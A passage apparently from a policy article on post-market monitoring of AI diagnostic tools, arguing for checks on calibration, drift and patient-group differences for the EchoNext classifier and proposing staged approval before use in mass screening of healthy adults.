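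El-Medany and colleagues want checks after sale to cover calibration, changes in performance over time and differences between patient groups. They also want a new assessment after changes to the device or its software. The Philips fault described earlier shows why the whole service needs monitoring as well as the algorithm. Clinics can't do all of this themselves. For example, without access to EchoNext's underlying scores, they can't see whether those scores are drifting towards the threshold.

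Stricter monitoring wouldn't have to delay every new product. A regulator could clear a classifier first for breathless patients, where a larger share of alarms are correct and most people will have further tests anyway. Before extending its use to healthy adults, the company would have to supply results from that group, including scans of some who tested negative. This would slow the move into mass screening, where the evidence is weakest, without keeping the product from patients who already need a diagnosis.
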